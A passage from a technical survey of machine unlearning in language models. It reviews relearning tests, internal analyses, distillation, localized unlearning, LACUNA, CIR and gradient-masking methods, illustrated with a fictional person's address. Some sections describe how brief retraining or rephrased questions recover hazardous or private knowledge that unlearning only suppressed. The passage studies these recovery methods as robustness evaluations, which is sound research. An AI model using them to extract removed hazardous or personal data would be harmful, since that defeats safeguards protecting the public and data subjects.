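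Deeb and Roger also give a strict definition of removal. If the true answer had been "heron49", the weights after unlearning should be the same, apart from chance differences. This means the mutual information between the weights and the answer should be zero.

They tested gradient difference, RMU and training on incorrect answers, mainly on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Three of the four forget sets covered knowledge from pretraining: the years of historical events, general exam questions, and hazardous knowledge from a benchmark called WMDP. The fourth contained the birth years of invented people, which the model first learned through fine-tuning. In each run, they retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. The main results come from unlearning that reduced accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%.

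Recovery is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For knowledge from pretraining, recovery was at least 88% with every method. Stronger unlearning didn't prevent recovery. Even when RMU damaged the model so much that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, the model still did well on the historical years after retraining.

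The 88% slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because the questions were multiple choice and a model can get some right by guessing. Suppose the original model scored 70% and the unlearned one 61.6% on four-option questions. The ratio is 88%, but it falls to 81% if we subtract from both scores the 25% expected from guessing.

The invented birth years gave a different result. Recovery was again high with RMU, but below 35% with gradient difference and training on incorrect answers. A model that had never learned the birth years scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining, so if the original model knew nearly all of them, these two methods may have erased most of what fine-tuning had added. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes more superficial changes than pretraining does, and that these are easier to reverse. TOFU also uses facts learned through fine-tuning, so success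 on it may not carry over to an address learned in pretraining.

They also tested a case in which they knew where the facts were. They taught a model the birth years with the upper half of its layers frozen, then made it unlearn some of them with the lower half frozen, so the unlearning couldn't change the layers that had learned the facts. Accuracy on the forgotten birth years fell to 35%, and retraining on other people's birth years brought it back to 83%. The test therefore detected the same kind of suppression as the edit to layer 20 in the first section.

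A good score on V shows that knowledge survived, but a poor score doesn't prove that it is gone, because the model might block each fact separately. Unblocking the neighbours' addresses then wouldn't unblock Ilse Varga's. The test also doesn't suit skills such as programming, which are hard to divide into independent parts.

In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a blog post about the work, Roger describes current methods as "much closer to refusal training than to information removal". A commenter objected that even after perfect removal, a little training on related material might restore the missing information. Roger replied that an attacker could exploit this too. The objection is somewhat persuasive for a connected subject such as the Harry Potter novels, but much less so for independent facts, because a model can't work out one person's birth year from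 other people's.

More recent tests have also recovered knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) found that brief retraining restored hazardous knowledge in models from every method tested, although more slowly for a localized method (a type covered in the next section). *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that, for five methods, questions requiring several steps of reasoning usually recovered more knowledge than direct questions. This suggests that a model trained not to answer one question can still reveal the fact when asked another way.

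### What changes inside the model

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, looked for the changes responsible for forgetting. They made two models with seven billion parameters forget well-known concepts such as Harry Potter. One method was gradient difference, and the other was DPO, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. They then restored one kind of component at a time to its original state, five layers at once, and measured how far the outputs returned to normal:

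recovery score = 1 − (difference from the original model after restoring) / (difference before restoring)

Hong and colleagues restored different parts of an unlearned model to their original state and scored how much knowledge returned. Restoring the value columns of the MLP layers gave a score below 0.001, whichever layers they chose. Restoring attention's output in later layers raised the score above 0.3, and restoring the activity of the MLP neurons in just the last two or three layers raised it to 0.8 or more. Restoring both raised it above 0.9. They conclude that unlearning changes how a model retrieves knowledge and leaves the stored values largely intact.

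The first result alone wouldn't establish this. In the one-neuron example, restoring v from 2.24 to 3 has no effect while k is 0. But restoring k to 2 brings back a push of about 4.5 out of the original 6, which is possible only because most of v survived. The high scores for restored activity are therefore the better evidence.

Even so, the restored activity comes from the original model, whose earlier layers may already have recalled the fact, so it could contain part of the answer. The last layers' values may also be general vocabulary that the model needs for many answers. The experiment shows that the unlearned values can still express the forgotten knowledge, but the relearning tests are stronger evidence that the model still holds it.

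Unlearning also changes which words in a prompt influence the answer. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, studied six methods and three models. They removed each token in a prompt, one at a time, and measured how much less likely the model's answer became. On questions about the news, models relied on the same key words as before unlearning in about 70% of cases where they still answered correctly, but in 35% of cases where they now got the answer wrong. The gap was smaller for questions about the Harry Potter books (50% and 28%) and for multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology (24% and 18%).

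This doesn't show that losing track of the key words causes the forgetting, since a wrong answer would depend on different words anyway. The study also measured influence on the output, not the attention heads themselves. But drawing a model's attention to the key words recovered an average of 31% to 54% of the lost answers, depending on the dataset, without changing any weights. Some of these may be lucky guesses, because the researchers tried different combinations of key words and some questions were multiple choice.

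When unlearning went too far, the models ignored the whole prompt and wrote nonsense. The researchers attribute this to the forget loss penalizing every token in the text, including common words such as "when" and "get".

### Forecasting recovery

Retraining every unlearned model is expensive, so researchers have looked for internal signs that knowledge will return. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, compare three models: the original, the unlearned one, and one that never saw the forget set. They copy the residual stream at one layer of the unlearned model into the original model and record how far the log-probability of the right answer falls. They then do the same with the model that never saw the forget set:

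erasure at a layer = fall with the unlearned model's state / fall with the never-trained model's state

A weighted average over layers gives a depth score between 0 (intact) and 1 (erased to the level of the never-trained model). This score was better than 19 other measures at distinguishing models that had learned the TOFU facts from models that hadn't.

Depth varied greatly, even within one model. A model trained to reply "I don't know" scored 0.62 on yes/no questions but below 0.05 on all other types, such as names and book titles. Because the score depends on activations, the weights may still hold a fact that the model no longer retrieves, whatever the score.

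*Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether another internal measure predicts recovery. The researchers examined 398 public models that had been made to forget TOFU authors using eight methods. Each question pointed to an author without giving the name. The researchers translated the states of the middle and later layers into words by approximating what the remaining layers would do, then checked whether part of the author's name was among the top ten. They counted only questions where the model didn't output the name. In 85% of the models, the name appeared more often than in a model that had never learned about the authors. The median model's rate was 69% of the way from that model's rate to the original model's.

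Song and colleagues then retrained some of the models on a few forgotten authors and tested them on other forgotten authors. Models with more internal access recovered in fewer steps (a rank correlation of −0.70) and recovered more facts (0.35). The second correlation rose to 0.71 when the measure also counted words from the answers and models were compared only with others from the same method, but it was only 0.18 among models that had passed the usual test of forgetting.

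The measure did little better than chance at predicting which facts would return, so a company couldn't use it to show that Ilse Varga's address in particular was gone. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning blocks a route shared by many facts, and that retraining on a few of them reopens it for the rest. This fits Hong and colleagues' account, in which unlearning changes how facts are retrieved.

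Training models to score well on the internal access measure backfired. With the strongest penalty, internal access fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that came back after retraining rose from 28% to 39%. The training apparently made the knowledge harder for the measure to detect without erasing it.

The same study contains some of the best evidence that unlearning can erase facts. Song and colleagues compared models with high and low depth scores, a measure from Lee, Kim and Jo. With gradient difference, the high-scoring model recovered only 2.5% of the facts, while the low-scoring one recovered 80%. With RMU, the figures were 0% and 70%. General damage doesn't explain the gradient difference result, because the high-scoring model also had better general ability. More than half of the NPO models showed no more internal access than the never-trained model.

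The same method can therefore erase or merely suppress a fact, depending on its settings, at least when the model learned the fact through fine-tuning.

### Same outputs, different weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, examined what would happen if an unlearning method got the outputs exactly right. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean text, and a second model, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's predictions in both languages until almost no difference remained. They also trained a third model, which started from random weights, to match the oracle in the same way.

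All three models now behaved like a model that had never learned Korean. When the researchers trained them on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model picked it up quickly, while the third model learned about as slowly as the oracle. The result was the same when the researchers tried to remove multiplication and division instead.

The two students had the same teacher and nearly identical outputs, so the difference must come from their initial weights. A newly initialized student learns from the teacher's outputs and inherits no weights in which old knowledge could survive. The result is also a problem for the approximate definition of unlearning that compares only behaviour, because a model can behave on the tested inputs like one that never saw the forget set and still hold the knowledge in its weights.

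A developer who had an oracle wouldn't need to unlearn anything, so the researchers used ordinary unlearned models as teachers. The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. How well a student resists relearning depends on its teacher. In the arithmetic test, the RMU teacher had lost much of its addition and subtraction but could still do some multiplication and division, and its student was less resistant to relearning. Similarly, a teacher that still favoured "heron48" in some contexts could pass the address on to its student.

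Training a fresh student is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

With α = 0, the old weights stay as they are, and with α = 1, none of them remain. Larger values of α made relearning slower but required more repair. At its strongest setting, this method produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation that retraining needed.

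The method worked less well on hazardous knowledge in Gemma-2-2B, a pretrained model with two billion parameters. Relearning slowed, but the model's general-knowledge score fell by an average of 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers think they repaired the model too briefly, using only 0.015% as much text as its original training. They also removed whole areas of ability, so it is unclear how well the method would work for a single fact, such as an address. The method doesn't require knowing where the knowledge is stored, but it damages weights throughout the network, so distillation has to repair everything the model should keep.

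## Does unlearning work better when it targets the weights that hold the knowledge?

An engineer who knew which weights held Ilse Varga's address could change those and leave the rest of the network alone. Localized unlearning attempts this by using a localization method to pick a small set of weights, then training only those weights with an ordinary unlearning loss. The usual reason, given by Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, is that other knowledge should stay intact if training changes only the weights linked to the target knowledge. A second hope is that changing the right weights will erase the address, while changing other weights can only hide it. These two claims need different tests, and much of the disagreement about localization comes from treating them as one.

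### Lookup and extraction

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) makes the best case for localization in language models. It builds on earlier studies of how models recall facts and divides recall into two stages. In the lookup stage, MLP layers add facts about a subject to the residual stream at the position of the subject's name. In the extraction stage, later components select the requested fact and turn it into an answer.

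Causal tracing and similar methods score a component by its effect on the output. Guo and colleagues suspected that these scores favour components in the extraction stage, which act directly on the answer and handle many facts. Training those components would stop them from extracting a fact but leave it in the residual stream, where other components could still extract it.

They tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using a dataset of 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. To find the lookup layers, they trained linear classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer, and chose the MLP layers where accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned only those layers to assign 16 or 64 athletes a wrong sport, with extra loss terms to preserve other facts and general language ability. For comparison, they fine-tuned components chosen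 by output-based methods, random components, and the whole model. The lookup layers, output-based components and random components all had the same number of weights.

The models trained at the lookup layers beat the other selections by more than 40% at applying the new sport to multiple-choice questions, a format that training had not used. Guo and colleagues also ran Deeb and Roger's relearning test, retraining each model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and testing it on the other half. Retraining brought back up to 63% of the old answers in models edited at the sites that causal tracing had picked, and about 20% in models edited at the lookup layers. A linear classifier could still recover the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly after output-based edits, but much less well after lookup edits.

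Only this one task supports the relearning result. On CounterFact, retraining recovered almost nothing whichever components the researchers had trained, so the test couldn't distinguish between the methods. In another task, they trained the model to give golf as the sport of every player of one other sport, and most choices of components performed about equally well.

The task also involved replacing facts, which isn't quite the same as removing them. If the 20% is plain accuracy, it is below the one third a model would get by guessing among three sports. Many of the answers probably still followed the edit, so the low figure may partly reflect how firmly the model had learned the new sport.

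Guo and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing, since training the components it picked often worked no better than training the whole model. But they disagree with the broader conclusion that localization doesn't help.

### Resetting parts of an image classifier

Work on image classifiers provides further support and a useful control. *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* (Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called DEL, which scores each weight by the size of the product of the weight and its gradient on the forget set. DEL then finds the channels (groups of weights that produce one output, like a neuron) with the highest-scoring weights, resets them to fresh starting values, and retrains them on the retain set. Resetting discards whatever those weights held, which the losses in the previous section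 may not do.

The researchers compared each unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set. In one test on small photographs, they reset 16% of the weights, chosen by a localization method, and accuracy on the forget set was 2.9 percentage points above the retrained model's. When they reset random channels instead, with the same number in each layer, it was 8.6 points above. The choice of weights also mattered for two other localization methods, which came about five points closer to the retrained model than their random counterparts.

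Theories about where networks memorize did not help much in choosing which weights to reset. Earlier research had placed memorization in the layers nearest the output, but resetting only a few of those layers barely lowered accuracy on the forget set. When the forget set was a random sample of all the training images, scoring weights on the entire training set worked about as well as scoring them on the forget set. Some of the weights DEL finds may therefore matter for memorization in general.

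The forget sets here contained about a tenth of the training images, which is far more to remove than one address. The researchers also judged success by the models' outputs and didn't test whether retraining would bring the forgotten images back.

### Unlearning in the wrong columns

A controlled experiment from 2025, however, suggests that targeting does not help. The researchers first compared three published localization methods with random choice on TOFU, using Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B. Each method picked 10% of the value columns in the MLP layers, and NPO then trained only those columns. Training a random 10% gave better results than using any of the three methods.

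This might only mean that the methods had picked the wrong columns. To rule that out, the researchers decided for themselves where the knowledge would go:

1. They fine-tuned a model on the retain set alone, which gave them a reference model that had never seen the forget set.
2. They chose a random 10% of the value columns and taught the model the forget set by training only those columns.
3. They then made the model unlearn the forget set, either by changing only the columns that had learned it or by changing only a different random 10%.

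Targeting the right columns gave no advantage. The researchers tried four unlearning methods on both models, with five runs each. They scored the trade-off between forgetting and retention over the whole course of unlearning, and how well a model had forgotten by the time its general ability fell to 95% of its starting level. None of the sixteen differences was statistically significant, and the wrong columns did better in seven. With NPO on Llama, for example, the trade-off score was 0.619 for the right columns and 0.625 for the wrong ones.

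The researchers wondered whether the losses were too indirect, since they only specify the final output. So they trained the columns to reproduce the reference model's MLP outputs at every layer. The wrong columns matched those outputs about as well as the right ones, which is possible because training can make one column cancel what another adds.

Boglioni and colleagues cite this experiment and the one by Hase and colleagues as evidence that success doesn't depend on targeting the weights that localization methods select. This experiment is strong evidence against the first claim for localized unlearning, because even perfect localization did not protect the retained knowledge. However, the researchers deliberately left out methods that train on the retain set, and those methods might make better use of the right location.

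The experiment can't settle the second claim because it measures only what the model outputs or computes. When unlearning was confined to the wrong columns, the columns that had learned the forget set stayed frozen, so they kept everything training had written into them. The two conditions still scored equally, so these measures can't distinguish erasure from suppression. A relearning test on both sets of models could have shown a difference, but the researchers didn't run one.

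### LACUNA

Boglioni and colleagues also planted knowledge in chosen weights, but they tested whether it would return. They started from two open models, OLMo 2 (one billion weights) and OLMo 3 (seven billion), and took 1,200 invented people from a dataset of synthetic personal information. They split the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights in most of the network.

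They then continued pretraining on a mixture of ordinary text, web-style pages about the invented people, and questions and answers about them. Ordinary text could change every weight, while text about a person could change only the 5% that belonged to that person's group. This restriction had little effect on the models' general abilities. With only 1% or 2% of the weights per group, the models memorized too little to be useful.

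The people to forget come from three of the groups, and the people to remember come from the other three. The knowledge to remove therefore lies in a known 15% of the eligible weights.

To calculate localization precision, LACUNA gives each weight a score for how it changed during unlearning, such as the size of the change or how far it reversed the change from learning. Precision is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the known 15% has a higher score than a randomly chosen weight from outside it. A perfect method has a precision of 1, and a method that changes weights without regard to where the knowledge is has a precision of 0.5. The researchers tried several kinds of score and reported the highest precision for each method.

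They tested SimNPO, AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which uses gradients to find the parts of a network where the forget and retain sets differ most. They also built OracleGrad, which is gradient difference with access to the answer: it may change only the 15% of weights that learned the forget set. These are the results for email addresses in the smaller model:

| Method | Tokens still right, forget set | Tokens still right, retain set | Change on a science test (points) | Localization precision |
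|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | −6 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100% | −18 | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100% | +2 | 0.915 |

SimNPO did well on the forget and retain sets, but its changes hardly favoured the weights that held the addresses. The pattern was the same for phone numbers, driver's licence numbers and birth cities, and in the larger model. No method except OracleGrad scored above 0.516. Using SimNPO to forget email addresses also lowered the larger model's MMLU score by about 29 points, compared with 1.5 for OracleGrad.

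To test whether the forgotten data could return, Boglioni and colleagues trained each unlearned model to answer questions about other people whose data it had memorized. They then asked each model for the data of 100 people whose data had been unlearned, with 200 attempts per person, and counted a leak if any attempt gave the right answer. OracleGrad leaked the fewest email addresses. SimNPO leaked more, and AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large share.

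### What OracleGrad can and can't prove

OracleGrad's precision of 0.915 follows from its design, since it can only change weights within the right 15%. Its low leakage is the more important finding, but its advantage over other methods is less consistent there than on precision. SimNPO resisted the attack just as well for phone and licence numbers, and MemFlex, with a precision of 0.500, leaked no phone numbers in the larger model. So a method can withstand this attack without targeting the right weights.

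The comparison also lacks a control, because the researchers didn't run gradient difference without the mask. OracleGrad differs from SimNPO in both its loss and the weights it can change, so some of its advantage could come from the loss. Plain gradient difference also did well on the invented birth years in Deeb and Roger's experiments, which supports this possibility.

The chance-level scores of the other methods are also weaker evidence against them than they seem. A weight's gradient depends on its input and on the effect of its output, whether or not that weight learned anything about Ilse Varga. If two weights take input from the same neuron and their outputs have similar effects, an unlearning step will change both by about the same amount, even if only one of them belongs to her group.

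LACUNA scatters each group over individual weights at random, so an ordinary gradient method can hardly follow the pattern. In preliminary tests, the models memorized about as well when each group was given whole attention heads and neurons instead. Unlearning methods might score higher on those models, but Boglioni and colleagues used the scattered version for all their later experiments.

The task was easier than a real request in that the forget and retain sets always covered different kinds of data, such as one group's email addresses and another group's licence numbers. The sets differed because some methods performed poorly when both covered the same kind of data, and AlphaEdit couldn't separate them at all. Ilse Varga's request is harder because the model has to forget her email address and keep her neighbour's.

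### A correct map can point to the wrong place

Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, argue that where a fact is stored shouldn't decide where to intervene. They taught Qwen2.5-7B synthetic facts, some through a LoRA module and some through the model's own weights. A localization score separated the two groups of facts almost perfectly, at 0.981 on the same scale as LACUNA's precision.

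They then unlearned 36 facts with NPO, once by changing the LoRA module and once by changing about the same number of the model's own weights. Changing the module worked better for 35 of the facts, regardless of which part held them. Changing the part that held the fact worked better for only 17 of the 36, which is about what we should expect if each part held half the facts and one part was nearly always easier to train.

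"Better" here means more forgetting with less damage to other outputs. If the model's own weights hold Ilse Varga's address and unlearning changes only the module, anyone who can remove the module gets the address back. The experiment therefore shows only that the place where knowledge is stored is a poor guide to an efficient intervention. Like the experiment with the wrong columns, it doesn't show whether that place is also a poor guide to a lasting one.

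Qian and colleagues propose choosing weights by the predicted effect of the unlearning step itself. For each group of weights, they use gradients to estimate what a small step would do, and then calculate

score = (predicted forgetting − predicted damage) / (change on neutral text + a small constant).

Predicted damage is the larger of two estimates, one for the retain set and one for other behaviour that needs protection, or zero if both are negative. With this score, the best columns for NPO and the best for SimNPO shared only about a quarter of their members, although the facts to forget were the same. The ranking of existing localization methods on LACUNA also depended on the loss. Projected Causal ranked first of ten with NPO and eighth with SimNPO.

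On a version of TOFU, the new score, combined with a later check that can swap some columns during unlearning, beat random columns by only 0.005 with NPO and 0.007 with SimNPO. Random columns beat columns picked by a storage score there, but on LACUNA the storage score beat random choice with both losses.

LACUNA's confined knowledge probably doesn't explain this result, because its planted weights are scattered across all the columns and no choice of columns could have matched them. The new method also wasn't consistently best. With gradient difference on LACUNA, five of the eight rival methods had a higher average.

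### When the right place could help

If we judge unlearning only by a model's answers and its remaining abilities, the evidence from language models gives little reason to look for the weights that hold a fact. Changing any of many sets of weights can cancel the fact, and the easiest weights to train for this needn't be the ones that changed when the model learned it.

Which weights unlearning changes seems to matter more for whether the fact can return. Deeb and Roger's experiment with frozen layers fits this, since retraining largely undid unlearning in layers that hadn't learned the facts. OracleGrad's results on email addresses and Guo and colleagues' results on athletes suggest the same, each with the reservations above. The most direct test would apply the same unlearning loss either to the weights that hold the fact or to weights that don't, then try to retrain the fact in both cases.

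Even if that test favoured targeting the right weights, an engineer would still have to find them. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that finding the right layers, which is much easier than finding individual weights, may be enough to gain some robustness.

Weights shared between facts are the harder obstacle. In LACUNA, data about the people to forget and data about the people to remember trained separate weights, so OracleGrad could change its 15% of the weights without altering what the model had learned about the others. Ordinary training doesn't separate facts this way, so even a perfect map of where they are stored wouldn't remove the overlap between related facts that Chang and colleagues' experiments suggested.

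Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that memories in ordinary models may not be very localized. They suggest confining sensitive data to chosen weights during training, an approach the next section covers.

### Choosing directions

Two facts can use the same weights and still differ in the directions they use. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, build on this. They start from a version of the interference term for deep networks. Let a be the activations that enter a weight matrix for a single token, and g the gradient that comes back to its output. The overlap between the updates for two facts is then

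(a₁ · a₂) × (g₁ · g₂).

These vectors contain mostly general information. A sentence about the capital of France activates much the same features as one about the capital of Spain, and the next word in both should be a city. In Llama-3.2-1B, the update that unlearns "The capital of France is Paris" had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the update for Spain and Madrid, but only around 0.08 with updates for more distant facts. Its similarity with the update for the same fact was 0.54 in German and 0.04 in Portuguese. Unlearning a fact in one language may therefore damage similar facts more than it affects the same fact in another language.

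Blocking individual weights limits the damage less well than blocking whole rows and columns of the matrix. Sondej and Yang used a third fact, about Italy and Rome, to predict which parts of the update would do damage. When they blocked the suspect weights one by one, the damage to the Madrid fact was 33% of the effect on a reworded version of the Paris fact. When they blocked whole rows and columns, it was 5%. Each row corresponds to one entry of the gradient and each column to one activation, so shared features produce stripes across the whole matrix. The pattern within a stripe varies from fact to fact, so a weight-by-weight filter misses much of the stripe.

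Features don't correspond neatly to single activations either, so CIR removes directions. Over the whole forget set, it collects the activations entering each MLP layer and the gradients arriving at that layer's output. It then finds the average of each and the directions in which each varies most, and subtracts these common parts before computing the update. The final version removes 24 directions from the activations and 36 from the gradients.

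Suppose the activations for Ilse Varga's address are (3, 1, 0) and those for her neighbour's are (3, 0, 1), where the first number stands for "a question about an email address". The dot product of the two vectors is 9, and that of her vector with itself is 10, so an ordinary update for Ilse Varga affects the neighbour's answer 90% as strongly as her own. Setting the first number in her vector to zero gives (0, 1, 0). An update based on this vector doesn't affect the neighbour's answer, but it has only a tenth of the former effect on Ilse Varga's, so unlearning needs larger steps or more of them.

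AlphaEdit's projection works on the same principle, but it protects only input directions, which it finds from a sample of other facts. CIR filters both vectors and can find the common directions using only the forget set.

### How well CIR resists retraining

Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with the WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. They combined it with a loss that pushes the MLP outputs away from their original values, and stopped unlearning once the model's loss on Wikipedia text rose by 0.1%. They allowed a 3% rise for two other methods, gradient difference and Circuit Breakers (which disrupts activations in the residual stream). They then retrained all the models for 100 rounds on other facts from the same field.

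After this, CIR had lowered accuracy on the biology questions 80 times as much as the better of the two rival methods, and 30 times as much on the cybersecurity questions. These ratios reflect the rivals' weakness as much as CIR's strength. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, so a ratio of 80 means that the better rival lastingly reduced accuracy by at most about 1.25 points.

The choice of layers also mattered, but only with CIR. In cybersecurity runs without training on a retain set, accuracy after retraining was 55% to 57% with the Circuit Breakers loss alone, whichever layers it targeted. With CIR and the MLP loss, accuracy was 37% when the researchers targeted layers 6 to 12 and 41% to 48% when they targeted other layers. Knowing roughly where to intervene may therefore help once the update is specific enough.

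Sondej and Yang also suggest why so much unlearning is reversible. In 50 unlearning runs, retraining never raised accuracy above the level it had reached during unlearning when the loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%. Unlearning up to that point lasted, but retraining could usually reverse what came later. They suggest that the later unlearning comes from damage to general features, which retraining on any related text repairs. This agrees with Song and colleagues' suggestion that unlearning blocks a route shared by many facts. However, Sondej and Yang found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, so it may not hold for other models and data.

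The relearning test may also overstate how well CIR works. Such a test can miss facts that a model still holds but blocks one by one, and CIR might block facts this way because it is designed to leave shared features alone. A stricter test would retrain the model on the forgotten facts themselves and check whether it learns them faster than a model that had never learned them.

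## Can training put knowledge where it can later be removed?

The LACUNA models in the previous section held each invented person's data in known weights because the training program stopped that text from changing any other weights. Developers could do the same for material they may later want to delete, so that nobody would have to search for where it is stored. But they would have to decide what to separate before the model learns it.

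### Routing gradients

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a general way to control which text changes which weights. For each piece of training text, the developer supplies a mask m for some of the network's activations, usually made of ones and zeros. In place of an activation a, the network computes

m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a),

where stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient through. The sum always equals a, so the model's predictions stay the same. Where m is 0, however, the gradient ends there, and the weights that produced the activation learn nothing through it.

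Cloud and colleagues add neurons to some layers, train the model so that chosen tokens mainly update the new neurons, and then delete those neurons to remove what the model learned from those tokens. A little more training on other text repairs the damage caused by the deletion.

The researchers tried this on a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed just 20 virology tokens, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.94 on general web text and by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology. After a brief repair, and retraining on two of the hazardous texts, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology but only 0.03 above on web text. Most of the initial rise was therefore general damage that was quickly reversed. The lasting rise on biology was still 0.17 when the researchers excluded the 20 routed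 tokens from the measurement, so the model had also lost some related knowledge.

### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM. It reserves a small part of every layer for the target subject. In their experiments this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 or 4,096 MLP neurons. The program then treats training text in one of three ways:

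- Text labelled as belonging to the target subject passes through the whole network. The program computes all the gradients, then sets them to zero outside the reserved weights, so only the reserved weights change.
- For a sample of the text on other subjects (10% to 25% of it), the program switches the reserved weights off. The rest of the network has to predict this text without them.
- All remaining text trains the whole network normally. It may include target text that nobody has labelled.

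At the end, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The model has already been trained to work without them, so this should do less general damage than it did in the virology test.

SGTM also fixes a flaw in the earlier method. In the key-value description of an MLP layer, blocking the gradient at a neuron's activity protects the neuron's key but not its value, because the value's gradient depends only on how active the neuron is and on the error at the layer's output. Training on target text could therefore still change the values of ordinary neurons. SGTM prevents this by blocking the gradients of the weights themselves.

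### Absorption

Labels are never complete, so it matters where the model stores what it learns from unlabelled target text. Cloud and colleagues found that much of this knowledge also goes into the reserved weights, an effect they call absorption. They propose that labelled text first builds features in the reserved weights that also respond to related unlabelled text and improve the model's predictions on it. The remaining error is then smaller, so the other weights receive a smaller gradient and learn less.

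Suppose a Spanish word needs a score of 6, and the reserved neurons already supply 5. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient at the output is 1, compared with 6 without those neurons.

In one experiment, they routed the gradients for the token "California" to one coordinate of the residual stream. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that coordinate also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", even though they had not routed the gradients for those tokens.

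A comparison with DEMix, an older design, supports the explanation. DEMix gives each kind of text its own MLP and uses only one at a time. Unlabelled target text goes through the ordinary MLP, so the reserved MLP can't reduce the error on that text. Cloud and colleagues found no absorption in DEMix.

To test for absorption, Shilov and colleagues took a bilingual model trained with SGTM to keep Spanish in the reserved weights, turned off all the masks, and measured the gradient for each test story relative to the size of the weights. Spanish stories produced much larger relative gradients in the reserved weights than in the others, and English stories did the opposite, as absorption predicts. But the ordinary weights received gradients of nearly the same size from Spanish as from English, so Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients must matter too. The model had also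 trained with perfect labels, so the test shows where unlabelled text would go once the separation exists, but not while it is forming.

Absorption should work best for what the labelled and unlabelled texts share, such as Spanish vocabulary. If Ilse Varga's page had no label, reserved neurons trained on other people's pages might predict that an address comes next, but they couldn't predict "heron48". The error on those tokens would stay large, so ordinary weights could learn them too. None of these experiments tested absorption on single arbitrary facts.

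### Removing Spanish

The bilingual model had 64 million parameters and was trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. Shilov and colleagues left some of the Spanish unlabelled, to imitate a classifier that misses part of the target material, and compared SGTM with data filtering, which leaves the labelled text out of training. Whenever any Spanish was unlabelled, SGTM removed more of the model's knowledge of Spanish than filtering did. It also did better than the original gradient routing on both languages.

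SGTM made the model slightly worse at English than filtering did. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model's final English loss was about the same as the filtered model's loss 80% of the way through training.

To find out how much Spanish had escaped into the ordinary weights, the researchers trained normal models on all the English and various small amounts of Spanish. They then looked for the amount that gave the same loss on Spanish as the SGTM model had after deletion:

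leakage = (Spanish tokens a normal model needs for that loss) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens that the SGTM model saw)

With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but predicted Spanish only as well as a normal model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. That is a leakage of about 0.7%, compared with 100% by definition for filtering. Leakage was between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell consistently as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

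These figures may overstate how well the method works. Deleting weights can make the probabilities of Spanish words far too low, perhaps worse than random guessing. The researchers corrected for this in their other tests by fitting a small adjustment to each token's score, but not when they measured leakage. Some of the high loss on Spanish could therefore come from badly scaled scores in a model that still knows some of the language.

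### Removing biology

The second experiment used real labels, which contained errors. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and used Wikipedia's own topic classifier to find the biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the text. They compared SGTM with a weak filter that removed only those articles and a strict filter that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

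They then trained each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model that had trained on everything. The table's three middle columns show how much less compute an ordinary model would need to do as badly. A high number is good for biology and bad for the other subjects.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General subjects | Biology tokens needed to recover |
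|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% | 92 million |
| Weak filter | about 95% | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
| Strict filter | about 95% | 67% | −15% | 92 million |
| RMU | – | – | – | 13 million |

Filtering has a negative penalty on general subjects because the compute it saves goes to training on more text about those subjects. The paper also gives SGTM's penalty on general subjects as 6%. The higher loss on biology was spread over many tokens rather than concentrated in a few that the model could no longer produce. Repeating the experiment with military history as the target gave the same pattern.

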